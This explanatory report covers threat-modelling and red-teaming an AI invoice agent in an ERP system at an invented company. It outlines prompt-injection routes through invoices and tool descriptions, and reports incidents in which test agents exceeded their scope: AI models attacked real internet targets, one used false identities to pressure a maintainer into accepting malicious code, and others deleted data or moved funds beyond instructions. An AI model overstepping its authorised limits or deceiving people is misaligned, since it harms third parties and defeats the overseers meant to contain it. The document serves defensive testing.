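An outsider using AI can produce many convincing invoices and can also attack the ERP system itself. Onapsis' *The State of AI and ERP Security* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which AI models found the services an SAP system exposed, chose a way in, adapted published attack code and altered records such as bank details. Onapsis sells ERP security software, so it gains from alarming results, but the attack matters for the threat model because it bypasses Calder's agent, so improving the prompt would not affect it.

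A compromised tool maker already has Calder's trust, and may itself be a victim if someone has broken into its server. Microsoft counted 99 flaws published in 2025 in software related to MCP, and reported 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The only harmful part of a malicious component may be a few sentences in a tool description, which a scanner looking for malicious code would miss.

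### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also lose money when everybody involved is honest. Microsoft's guidance includes accidents, such as users who trust wrong answers or assume that safeguards exist. Its red team's seven newer categories are less helpful here because, as *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* by the data security company Cyera points out, they all assume an attacker. The red team's original taxonomy did include hallucinations and other failures that need no attacker. Cyera gives OWASP some credit for its entry on "rogue agents", which covers agents that drift into harmful behaviour by themselves.

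Cyera also tried to count such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). It collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, then used a language model followed by manual review to identify 344 relevant to companies. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker. Deletions were the largest group of cases with actual damage, at 65. Another 19 involved financial loss, and 23 were silent errors, such as invented records that passed for real ones.

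The totals deserve some caution because the three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Most of the examples concern coding agents, not ERP systems, but one is close to Calder's concerns. A user told an agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved almost the whole balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, to another account.

At Calder, the most likely accident is paying the same invoice twice. A haulier emails an invoice numbered 1043, then a week later sends a reminder with a copy attached, numbered INV-1043. The ERP system checks for duplicates by comparing invoice numbers exactly, so it finds none. Three-way matching would catch a second invoice for the motors, because the first has used up the goods receipt. Transport has no goods receipt, so Calder pays the haulier's second invoice too.

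### Calder's register

The register combines the results. Each row describes one threat, and the last column gives a test that would show whether the threat is real. All the details are invented.

| Threat | Entry point | Steps | Business harm | Existing control | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Redirected payment | Emailed invoice | Text leads the model to request a new account number; the tool saves it live; the payment run uses it | Money goes to a thief | Prompt tells the model to save a draft for a clerk | Send hostile invoices to a test system and see whether a live record changes without a clerk |
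| 2. Leaked payroll data | Employee's question | Employee asks about pay; the agent runs the payroll report | Staff learn colleagues' pay and bank details | Prompt restricts the agent to suppliers | Log in as a warehouse clerk and ask for a fictitious employee's record |
| 3. Duplicate payment, no attacker | Invoice sent twice | Number differs slightly; the duplicate check finds no match; a clerk approves both | Cash lost until the supplier returns it | Exact comparison of invoice numbers | Submit service invoices twice with small changes and count those that reach approval |
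| 4. False bank check | Bank-checking service under consideration | Attacker controls the service; it confirms the thief's account; the clerk relies on it | As in threat 1 | None yet | Connect a simulated service that gives false confirmations and see who notices |
| 5. False claim of approval | Invoice without an order | Supplier writes that a manager has approved it; the agent repeats this; the clerk approves | Payment for work nobody ordered | Clerk's approval | Submit matched invoices with and without the claim and compare the results |
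| 6. Split invoice | Two invoices from one supplier | Each stays below €25,000; the agent proposes two payments | Finance manager never sees a large charge | Approval limit for each payment | Submit two halves of one job and see whether anything connects them |
| 7. Flood of invoices | Mailbox | Outsider generates fake invoices; the agent reads them all; genuine ones wait | Late payments, higher model fees, hurried approvals | Spam filter | Send 480 invoices, ten days' worth, in an hour and measure delay and cost |
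| 8. Stolen agent login | Script containing the password | Outsider logs in as the agent and edits supplier records | As in threat 1, without any prompt | Password rules | Search scripts for the password, then try to log in from outside the agent's platform |

The list leaves out some threats from the catalogues because they don't apply. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 198 works, classifies threats by design choices such as where prompts come from and which resources the model can reach. Calder does not train its own model, so the team can leave the threat of poisoned training data to the provider and record that as an assumption.

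### Ranking by expected loss

A common way to rank threats is by expected yearly loss, which is how often each one happens in a year multiplied by what it costs each time. Calder's team applies this to three threats, using invented figures. In the first, a thief redirects several large payments in one weekly run.

| Threat | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
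| Redirected payments | 0.1 | €600,000 | €60,000 |
| Leaked payroll data | 0.05 | €1,000,000 | €50,000 |
| Duplicate payments by error | 4 | €8,000 | €32,000 |

Redirected payments rank first. If the team doubles the estimated frequency of the payroll leak to 0.1 a year, its expected loss becomes €100,000 and it moves to the top. The two threats tie at 0.06, so a much smaller increase would also change the order. The ranking therefore depends on whether a payroll leak happens once in 20 years or once in 17, which nobody at Calder can know because the company has only just built the agent.

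The team can find duplicate payments in the ledger, so the figure of four among 12,000 invoices is a count rather than a guess. The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. Calder can absorb €32,000 a year without much trouble, but one redirected payment run would cost as much as nearly 19 years of duplicates.

### The evidence on frequency

Published figures can't supply the missing frequencies. In June 2026, Onapsis ran the survey closest to the subject, questioning 204 senior security leaders at US companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 21.6% (about 44 people) reported at least one confirmed incident in the previous 12 months in which attackers had used AI to exploit a critical business platform. Another 15.2% suspected one.

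With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere between about 16% and 27% by chance alone, even if the sample were representative. A bigger problem is that the survey could count a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a deceptive email to an SAP administrator, even if the company has no embedded model. It would not count a supplier who types hostile text into an invoice by hand, which is the attack Calder fears most.

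It is also unclear how respondents confirmed that attackers had used AI, since nearly 69% lacked confidence that their defences could detect AI-based attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Enterprise ERP AI Adoption Outpaces Security Readiness*, adds that 15.1% believed agents might be working in their ERP systems but could not see where, so they could hardly count attacks on those agents. Onapsis presents the results alongside recommendations to buy its products. The survey is a reason to include the outsider with AI help among the attackers, but it gives no usable frequency for any row in Calder's register.

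For its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) compared experts' rankings with thousands of reported cases. Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks become public because companies work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom used the technique, or if victims blamed a forged invoice and never checked the model.

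Misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or programs act on, was among the most frequent problems in the incident data, though OWASP ranked it only seventh. Invicti, a security vendor, considers that rank too low. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, as reported by Claw Times, also suggests that ordinary errors are common. In the survey, 65% of organisations had had an incident caused by an agent in the past year, with 41% citing unintended actions in business processes. These figures support including accidents in the register, but Calder cannot use them to predict how often its own agent will cause one.

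### Ranking by reach and reversibility

Microsoft advises against ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. It says impact should set the priority and likelihood should shape the response, so that frequent failures get automatic controls, while people may handle rare and severe ones. It argues partly that behaviour seen once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. This argument does not apply to Calder, where one invoice in a million would mean one every 83 years. A better argument for a small company is that attacks are not random, because attackers who find wording that works can use it again the same day.

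Calder can judge impact from what it already knows about a threat's reach and reversibility. Reach is how many records or payments the threat could affect before anyone would notice, and the team recorded reversibility for every arrow on the map. Kovrr, a company that sells risk calculations, makes a useful simplification in its example of an invoice agent. The agent's permissions limit the damage however the attacker gets in, so a team can estimate severity once per agent and reuse the estimate for every route. Narrowing those permissions then reduces the severity for every route.

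| Threat | Reach before anyone notices | Can Calder undo it? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments | Any of 900 supplier records, and up to a week's payments | Not by itself once the bank has paid | High |
| Leaked payroll data | Every employee | No | High |
| Duplicate payments by error | One invoice at a time | Usually, by asking the supplier for the money | Lower |

Doubling a guessed frequency no longer changes the order, but the ranking is coarser. It ties two threats and would tie most others that use the agent's permission to change bank details. To separate tied threats, the team can return to the attack paths and count the independent controls an attacker must get past. Threat 1 has none if the model saves the change directly, so it ranks above threat 4, which requires an attacker to compromise another company first.

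Frequency still helps in choosing a remedy. Four duplicates a year justify a better automatic comparison of invoice numbers, amounts and dates. For the payroll leak, an administrator could remove the report from the agent's role in a few minutes, which would be quicker than agreeing on the leak's rank.

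## Deciding what the red team may test

Few companies have time to test every threat they have ranked. Calder has eight threats in its register and a budget of 20 person-days. The scope is a written agreement on which goals the testers will pursue, which systems they may attack and which methods they may use. It also protects the testers, because attacking a system without its owner's permission may be a crime.

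### Working back from what an attacker wants

If the team sets the scope by starting with something an attacker wants and working backwards, it has to include every component on the way. A scope that begins with a list of systems tends to follow the company's departments and leave out the connections between them.

The first goal is a redirected payment, and the team has traced the attack paths to it. The scope has to include the mailbox, the supplier portal, the prompt, the model, the agent's tools and its role in the ERP system, clerk A's screen and the payment approval. It can leave out the bank, because the attack has succeeded by the time the payment file leaves Calder.

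A second goal is to get a false entry into the ledger just before the accountants close the year, when staff are in a hurry. Calder's agent can't make journal entries, so the attacker would have to use an invoice. A dishonest supplier could bill for a service that nobody ordered and write that a manager had approved it. The components are nearly the same as for the first goal, but the testers need a system in which the year is about to close, and whoever reviews the accounts before closing has to take part.

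The route to a salary export is much shorter. An employee asks a question, the agent runs a report and the answer appears on a screen. No supplier or approver is involved, so the scope needs to cover only the agent, its role and the places where its answers end up, including any files it saves.

### The model, the integration or the whole process

The team then decides how much of each route to test at once. The costs in the table are invented estimates for the bank account goal.

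| Level | What it can find | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Whether hostile text changes what the model writes | 1 person-day | Tools, permissions and everything that happens after the model's reply |
| Integration | Whether hostile text changes a record in the ERP system | 6 person-days | Whether a person would have stopped it |
| Whole process | Whether the money would have left | 11 person-days, including the 6 above, plus the clerks' time | Rare failures, because people can judge only a limited number of cases |

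Tests of the model alone need few resources and are easy to repeat, but they often use general collections of harmful prompts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that testing a bank's chatbot with prompts unrelated to banking gives a misleading attack success rate. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still treat a sentence in an invoice as an authorised instruction.

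The choice between the other two levels depends on whether a person has a chance to stop the attack. When the agent saves a new account number straight into the live record, no clerk sees it happen, so including clerks in the test would cost money and reveal nothing about the change itself. On the draft route, clerk A is the main control, so a test without her can't show whether the fraud would succeed.

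### What the vendors permit

Calder can attack its own prompt at any time, but a vendor that hosts an ERP system for many customers decides what testing to allow, and vendors differ widely. The table gives the December 2026 policies of four vendors, including Workday, which sells finance and human resources software.

| Vendor | Permission | Main limits | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No prior approval for Azure, its cloud platform; customers should ask about Dynamics 365 | No denial of service, no phishing, nothing beyond a first proof | Encouraged within the customer's own area |
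| Oracle Fusion | Prior approval, based on a specific regulation, and a signed addendum | Ten days, once a year, outside testers from Oracle's list | Not mentioned |
| Oracle NetSuite | As for Fusion | Outside testers only, in a separate test system, no connectors | Not mentioned |
| SAP | Formal request | Only the layers that the customer manages, within an agreed period | Joule is on the list of products; SAP gives the detailed rules to customers who log in |
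| Workday | None in the main contract's clauses on security and customers' duties | No undocumented access, no disruption | Not mentioned in those clauses |

Microsoft is the most welcoming. It encourages customers to try to break out of its AI systems, including by "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt", as long as they stay within their own tenant (their separate area of the shared cloud service). Two of its limits could still affect a test like Calder's. Testers may not exploit a flaw beyond the "initial proof of concept", but measuring a success rate requires repeating the attack. Repetition seems defensible if the flaw is in the customer's own prompt or roles, but not if it is in Microsoft's software. Microsoft also forbids using its services for phishing, which could include emailing forged invoices to clerks through Outlook. It has waived prior approval since 2017, but only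 for Azure.

Oracle bases approval for testing Fusion on a regulatory requirement, so a manufacturer that only wants to know whether its agent is safe may not qualify. Customers may also need permission to test integrations they develop themselves, although neither Oracle nor anyone else tests them. Oracle allows one test per service in a calendar year unless it agrees otherwise in writing, so checking a repair may have to wait until January.

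Oracle excludes connectors from approved tests of NetSuite. It defines connectors as integrations that move customers' data to and from other companies' applications through those companies' interfaces. It is unclear whether that includes the AI Connector, which outside agents use to reach NetSuite. If it does, an approved test has to stop where the agent connects to NetSuite.

Oracle's documents aren't entirely consistent either. Oracle's *Security Evaluation or Penetration Test*, a page in the manual for its transport software, still says that such testing "is not permitted" for any of Oracle's hosted applications. A tester who relied on the newer policy would probably be right, but should get Oracle's approval before starting.

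SAP's *Customer Penetration Vulnerability Testing Request Process* applies to Joule, the AI Core service and the public cloud edition of S/4HANA, SAP's main ERP product. According to a SAPinsider article that promotes a testing firm, a request to test SAP's hosted ERP systems must state the scope, purpose, dates and tester, and testing is limited to the customer's configuration, custom code and extensions, with no denial of service or destructive payloads. A customer-built agent fits well within those limits, but Joule's own model and prompts probably don't, even though the request process covers Joule.

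Workday forbids customers to seek access in ways that its documentation does not describe or to knowingly disrupt the service, and it can suspend customers who put security at risk. Under its contract for Britain, Ireland and the Asia-Pacific region, test versions are part of the service, so the restrictions apply to them too. A separate acceptable use policy applies as well. A Workday customer should get written permission before sending any hostile documents.

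It is debatable whether a hostile invoice counts as a security test. It arrives by the usual route, involves no scanning and puts no unusual load on the vendor's computers, but its purpose is to make software do something it should not. The safest course is to describe the test plainly in the request, for example: "We will send invoices containing instructions to our own agent in our test system and see whether it changes fictitious supplier records." The model provider and the makers of connected tools need the same description, because an ERP vendor can give permission only for its own systems.

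### Evidence for the parts that customers may not touch

For everything else, a customer has to rely on tests by the vendor or firms it hired. Oracle offers customers who sign a confidentiality agreement summaries of its penetration tests for some cloud services. It also refers customers to the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about AI security controls. SAP says it commissions outside penetration tests and uses red teams. Workday provides audit reports and independent security reports on its applications and networks, and hires an outside firm to assess its application before each major release. It urges customers to use this material instead of making their own assessments, though they can pay to join an audit programme.

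Much of this evidence was designed for conventional software. An audit report can show that a vendor controls its administrators' access, and a questionnaire contains the vendor's own answers, but neither necessarily shows whether an invoice can mislead an agent. In June, Workday (2026) announced Agent Passport, which is closer to what customers need. It is a signed record of what each agent has been tested for, including prompt injection, and who did the testing. This is Workday's description of its own product, and a pass means little without details of the tests.

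Calder's team would put five questions to any vendor:

- Which versions of the agent and the model did the testers attack, and what has changed since?
- Did the hostile text arrive in documents and tool replies, or only in a chat window?
- Which tools and permissions did the agent have?
- How many attempts were there, and how many succeeded?
- Which of the flaws they found are still open?

If the vendor will not answer, Calder can record the component's resistance to attack as an untested assumption and give the agent fewer permissions.

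### A copy that behaves like the original

Testing payment redirection in a live ERP system may divert a real payment, so most tests should run in a copy. The copy needs the same roles, approval steps, prompts, tools and model version as production, but its employees and suppliers should be fictitious. Giving one of these employees an unusual salary, such as €61,347.19, lets testers check for leaks by searching every answer, file and log for that number.

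A copied system usually contains live settings, including suppliers' email addresses, the bank connection and stored passwords. Someone has to replace all of these before switching the copy on, or it may send remittance notices to real suppliers. Passwords need the most care. Oracle recounts a reported incident in which a coding agent used an overly powerful token outside its intended context and deleted production data and backups. Calder's copy should write payment files to a folder and deliver outgoing emails to a mailbox that only the testers can read, so they can still see what would have left the company.

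Differences between the copy and production can make the system look more or less secure than it is. If an administrator has switched off an approval step to speed up testing, attacks will look easier than they are. If the copy has 20 tidy supplier records instead of 900, the agent will never have to choose between two firms with nearly the same name. Roles can also differ. Kainos' *Viewers & Doers*, a guide from a company that sells testing software for Workday, advises customers to repeat their permission checks regularly in test systems, because the roles Workday supplies may have changed there.

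Calder can check for such differences by sending the copy 20 ordinary invoices that production has already processed. If the agent calls different tools or a different person has to approve the result, the team needs to find out why before any attack begins.

People's behaviour is harder to copy. Clerk A will know that she is in a test system and may be more careful than usual, or less careful because no money is at stake. A more realistic test would put a forged invoice into production with an account number that belongs to Calder itself, so that a successful attack would only move money between Calder's own accounts. But the forged invoice would be in the real ledger, and a mistake could affect a genuine supplier, so it would be better to try this only after the worst flaws have been repaired. Oracle's *Security Testing and Ethical Hacking* describes a cautious approach to production systems,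 in which Oracle's own testers, during less intrusive tests, exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm it.

### Why an automated tester needs isolation

If an AI model carries out the attacks, disconnecting the bank and the mailbox is not enough. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

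In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise.

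Calder's tester would probably be a commercial model with its filters on, and forging invoices is a milder task than breaking into a network. The incident is still relevant because AISI thinks the agent kept looking for other routes when the task proved difficult. A tester whose forged invoices keep failing might write to a real supplier.

A test system may be online even when everyone believes it is offline. Two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it on. In one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In September, Anthropic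 disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

These cases suggest two precautions for Calder. Before each session, someone should try to reach an outside address from the tester's machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The invented suppliers should also use only web domains that Calder owns.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. However, Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the company with the same name, kept going after it recognised that the system was real. The tester's prompt should state the scope, but a network rule has to enforce it. At Calder, the rule would allow connections to the copy and to the tester's model provider, and block everything else. A member of staff would watch the session and could end it.

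### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the instructions that testers and the company agree on before the first attack. They should name one person at the company who can halt the exercise at any hour, an administrator who can disable the agent's account, and a contact at each vendor. The testers stop and call the first of these if:

- they see real personal or supplier data;
- a test record appears in production;
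- a message reaches anyone outside the agreed scope;
- a vendor asks them to stop;
- they find signs of a genuine attack.

During an exercise, Calder's security staff may dismiss an attacker's forged invoice as one of the testers'. The testers should therefore keep a list of every hostile document they send, so that staff can check a suspicious document against it within minutes. A visible label such as "TEST" would be simpler, but the model or the clerk might react to it.

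If testers come across data they have no right to see, Microsoft tells them to stop, report it, delete it and not share it. The same rule suits a company's own data. Testers can note which record they reached and how, without keeping its contents. Oracle requires testers to stop at once if they may have crossed into another customer's area.

The testers write down the old value of every record they change and the time of the change. An administrator can undo everything in the copy by restoring a saved version. If a test invoice gets into the live ledger by mistake, an accountant cancels it with a reversing entry in the same period, which leaves an audit trail. A changed account number has to be restored before the next payment run. Tests that touch production should therefore avoid the day before a payment run and the last days before a period closes.

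Clerks who take part should know that an exercise will happen during the month, but not which invoices are forged. Managers should receive results for the group, not for individuals. If Calder punished a clerk for approving a forged invoice, her colleagues would learn to hide such mistakes.

The rules must also specify who may see the findings. Oracle requires customers to report all findings, and critical ones immediately. It treats them as confidential, so a customer may not be free to warn the maker of a connected agent about a flaw that affects both products. In its disclosure guidelines, SAP (2026) asks researchers to report flaws privately and wait about three months after a patch before publishing, because some customers install patches only monthly or quarterly.

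### Calder's scope

All the details of this scope are invented. Calder's ERP vendor has agreed in writing to the tests, which will run on a copy of the system. The 20 person-days include preparing the hostile documents and writing up the results, but not building the copy, which Calder's staff will do.

| Goal | What counts as success | Integration | Whole process | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
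| 1. Redirect a payment | The payment file in the copy contains the testers' account number | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 2. Put a false cost into the year's accounts | The copy's ledger includes a service that nobody ordered when the year closes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3. Export salaries | A user without payroll access obtains the invented employee's pay | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **9** | **20** |

| Component or method | In scope? | Reason |
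|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox and supplier portal | Yes | Outsiders can write to both |
| Prompt, orchestration software and model, tested together | Yes | All three goals depend on them |
| The agent's tools and ERP role | Yes | They determine what a misled model can change or read |
| Clerks A and B, and the accountant who reviews the year's figures | Yes, for goals 1 and 2 | They are the last controls before the loss |
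| Logs | Yes | Calder needs to know whether it could reconstruct an attack |
| The model on its own | No | The result would not change any decision about the agent |
| Bank connection | No, replaced by a folder | A mistake could move real money |
| The ERP vendor's servers and other customers' data | No | The vendor does not permit it; Calder will request test reports |
| Flooding the mailbox | No | It could disrupt the vendor's service |
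| Bank-checking service | No | Calder has not bought it yet |
| Duplicate and split invoices | No | Accounts-payable staff can test these without a red team |
| Search for the agent's password in scripts | No | An administrator can do this in half a day |

Redirecting a payment gets more than half the time because it could cost Calder a week's payments and the testers have to try both the direct route and the one through clerk A. The false cost needs less work on the integration because much of the preparation is the same, but the supplier's claim that a manager approved the work is aimed mainly at people. Salaries get three days because an administrator has already removed the payroll report from the agent's role, so the testers only need to find out whether the agent can still reach the same data another way.

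The copy still lets the agent save bank details directly, because production does. If the testers succeed by that route in the first few days, they will remove the permission from the copy and spend the remaining time on the route through clerk A.

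## Who should perform the exercises

Calder has agreed a scope and a budget of 20 person-days, and must now choose who will do the work. The people who know the invoice process best also built the agent or work with it every day, so a successful attack would expose their own mistakes. They should take part in the threat modelling sessions, but the red team should consist of other people, who are free to expose those mistakes.

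Threat modelling depends on knowledge that few companies write down. For example, the ERP administrator might remember copying the agent's role from a finance employee's, and somebody in accounts payable might know which hauliers send their invoices twice. An outsider might need weeks to find this out.

Red teaming checks whether these people are right about their own system. Microsoft based the first version of its list of agent failures mostly on interviews with practitioners and threat modelling with other companies. A year of attacks on working agents then confirmed some of its predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures that nobody had expected. Its testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, and the people who design an approval step are probably the least likely to doubt it. The testers wore approvers down with requests, or divided a harmful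 action into steps that each looked too small to need a review.

The two exercises can also interfere with each other. If clerk A attends the threat modelling sessions, she will learn how a forged invoice might deceive her and will be unusually well prepared when the red team later tests her. Calder therefore invites the accounts-payable supervisor instead.

### Seven candidates

The table compares the usual candidates. The integrator is the consultancy that sets up a customer's ERP system and connects other software to it.

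| Candidate | Access | Knows best | Independence and conflict of interest | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP vendor | Source code, its own prompts and servers | How the product works | Low, because a serious flaw could cost it sales | Each customer's mailbox, roles and approval rules |
| Integrator | The customer's settings, often as an administrator | Why each connection exists | Low, because it would be criticising its own work, and it may earn money from repairs | Mistakes in its own design |
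| Company's security team | Logs, networks and accounts, at any time | How the company detects and stops attacks | Moderate, because it works with the people it criticises and may have approved the agent | Accounting rules, and often language models |
| Internal audit | Most records and employees | Controls and fraud | Fairly high if it reports to the board, but the company still employs it | Technical attacks |
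| Outside specialist | Whatever the contract and the vendors allow | Attacks that worked elsewhere | High on paper, but it wants the next contract | Local habits, such as which telephone number a clerk uses |
| Researchers under a disclosure programme | The public product or a trial account | Unusual techniques | High, though striking findings bring them more attention | One customer's process, and dull but costly flaws |
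| Automated tools | Any interface that someone connects them to | Large collections of known attacks | Depends on who sells the tool and who sets it up | Harm that only someone who knows the business would recognise |

Only the vendor can test the parts of a hosted product that customers are not allowed to attack. The integrator is valuable in threat modelling because it made the design decisions, but it makes a poor red team because it would be looking for errors in decisions it once thought were right.

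Disclosure programmes invite outsiders to report flaws. They suit a vendor with thousands of customers better than they suit Calder, because strangers can reach Calder's agent only by sending forged invoices. Even for vendors, the programmes have shortcomings. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and Google's reward programme covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines.

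A flaw in an integration also tends to involve several companies. If a hostile invoice misleads Calder's agent, the fault could lie with the model provider, the agent platform or the maker of a tool. A company that receives a report does not normally pass it on, so the researcher has to file a separate one with each company. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several recipients. Until such forms are common, when a vendor mentions no flaws, it may be partly because the people who found them reported them elsewhere or gave up.

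Automated tools can try far more variants than a person can, but they need somebody to decide what counts as harm. A tool can easily detect a changed account number, but it is much harder for it to recognise that a payment is for work nobody ordered if the payment satisfies every rule.

### The case for an in-house team

The best-documented in-house team is Microsoft's, set up in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations. The team only looks for risks, and the product teams have their own resources for fixing them, so the testers have no reason to overlook a flaw because it would be tedious to repair.

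An in-house team can also attack a product again after each fix, as Microsoft did over several rounds with its Phi-3 models. This would matter at Calder too, because the agent's behaviour may change whenever the model provider releases a new version. A security employee could repeat the most important attacks the same week, while an outside firm would first need a contract and an opening in its schedule.

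Outsiders nevertheless keep finding serious flaws in Microsoft's products. Researchers at other companies found EchoLeak, ShareLeak, SearchLeak and the three ReLeak attacks, which shows that even a large and experienced team misses some flaws. This doesn't prove that outsiders are better at finding them, because Microsoft doesn't publish how many its own team caught before release.

Few ERP customers could copy Microsoft's arrangement. The paper has 26 authors, while Calder has two security employees (an invented detail). One of them reviewed the agent before its launch. If that employee now led the red team, every finding would raise the question of why the review had missed it.

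### The case for outside testers

Longpre and colleagues argue that the companies that build and deploy AI systems cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in ways its developers did not foresee. Outsiders bring independence as well as different knowledge and methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that even an internal audit department that works separately from the product teams is not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

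Their subject is the developers of the most advanced AI models, whose safety claims the public has to judge from outside. Calder is testing for its own benefit and doesn't have to convince outsiders, so it can accept less independence. It still has a smaller conflict of interest, because the manager who bought the agent would like a clean report.

Brundage and colleagues accept the common objection that the client pays outside testers too. They say the fee must not depend on the result, but that a tester might still expect favourable findings to bring future work. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees.

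By that measure, Calder itself poses little threat. A firm with three testers might sell 600 days a year, so Calder's 20 days would make up about 3% of its income. An integrator that sends the firm most of its clients would have far more influence, and so might an ERP vendor that decides which testers its customers may use. Calder should ask about these relationships as well as the firm's experience.

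Outside testers also need some of the budgeted days to learn how the company works. If two testers each need two days to understand Calder's invoice process, that takes a fifth of the 20 days. The map and the threat register shorten this learning time, but they also contain the threat modelling team's assumptions, so the testers should read both and then spend some time on routes that neither includes.

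For a company of Calder's size, the best arrangement is probably an outside specialist who leads the attack, with help from an employee who had no part in building the agent. The terms of the contract matter as much as the choice of firm:

- Calder pays a fixed fee, whatever the testers find.
- The testers choose their own methods within the scope.
- The firm does not sell the repairs or the products it recommends.
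- The managing director receives the report at the same time as the people who run the agent.
- The agent's developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the report records any objections with the testers' replies.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole result, including subcontractors' work. They cite research on financial audits that found better results when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. Calder can ask for the same signature at no extra cost.

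### The skills a team needs

An attack on an integration can pass through an invoice, a model, an ERP role and an accounting rule, so a red team needs people who understand each of these. The table gives an example of a finding that each skill would contribute, all invented except the one from Microsoft.

| Skill | Finding | Why a team without the skill would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| ERP process | The system has a shared record for one-off suppliers, with bank details taken from each invoice. The agent can propose a payment through it without changing any supplier record | The team watches only for changes to supplier records |
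| ERP authorisations | An administrator removed a role that let the agent save bank details, but a second role grants the same permission | The team sees that the first role has gone and assumes that the permission went with it |
| Language-model attacks | The agent ignores an invoice that orders it to change an account number, but obeys one that presents the new number as the correction of a typing error | The team tries a few blunt commands, sees them fail and concludes that the agent is safe |
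| Conventional application security | In a video-processing product, Microsoft's testers found an outdated component. A malicious file could make it contact internal systems | The team writes prompts and never examines the software that opens the files |
| Fraud and accounting control | The thief changes the account number back after the payment run. Calder's monthly check compares the first and last day of the month, so it finds no difference | The team stops when the payment file contains its account number and never asks how long the theft would stay hidden |

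Real attacks often combine these skills. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted text that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A prompt specialist without programming experience might have stopped after the first step.

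One person may have several of the five skills. An experienced ERP consultant may know both the purchasing process and the system of roles, and a security tester may know both web applications and language models. The skill technical teams most often lack is knowledge of fraud, which an internal auditor can supply. For several operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues called in subject experts because neither the testers nor a language model could judge the results. They found that models can spot hate speech but are less reliable judges in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The same is probably true of accounting, although they did not test it.

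If Calder hires different firms to test the ERP system and the model, someone has to see both sets of results. Brundage and colleagues warn that using separate contractors for conventional security tests and AI tests can leave gaps between them. This happened at Calder when two groups of specialists tested the model and the ERP system separately and missed the attack that ran through both.

### What vendors test and what they publish

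Oracle describes agent security as a shared responsibility. It provides platform controls, such as separating customers' data. The customer decides which data and tools each agent may use, which actions need approval, and how to monitor the agent and recover from its mistakes. Oracle can test whether its software enforces a role correctly, but only the customer can tell whether the role is too broad.

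The division becomes less clear when several companies contribute to one product. SAP's *Responsible AI* explains that SAP can be a provider, deployer, purchaser or integrator of AI systems. If an SAP assistant uses another company's model, SAP and that company could each assume that the other has tested how the assistant handles hostile documents, and the customer could assume that one of them has.

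SAPinsider's *Ethics, Security, and Compliance Drive SAP’s Responsible AI Framework* reports a presentation by Sudhakar Singh, SAP's head of responsible AI, at the company's Sapphire conference. He said SAP carries out threat modelling and risk assessments for its AI products, and that its own red teams try to break them before attackers can. The tests cover prompt injection, unauthorised access to data, and toxic or biased output. SAP also gets early access to partners' models to test them.

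The article gives no results, and leaves out which products the red teams attacked and who was on the teams. The term "red teaming" reveals little about the tests either. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed research papers and recent industry cases and found that the meaning of AI red teaming remained unclear. They think it can be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". SAP's tests may be thorough, but a customer can't tell from the description.

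Customers can check SAP's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers SAP's internal AI governance and several products, including Joule and AI Core. The standard is about how a company organises its work on AI, so like an audit report, the certificate does not show whether Joule would resist a forged invoice. SAP refers customers with security questions to its Trust Center or their account executive. An account executive's main job is to sell, so a written answer from the Trust Center is preferable.

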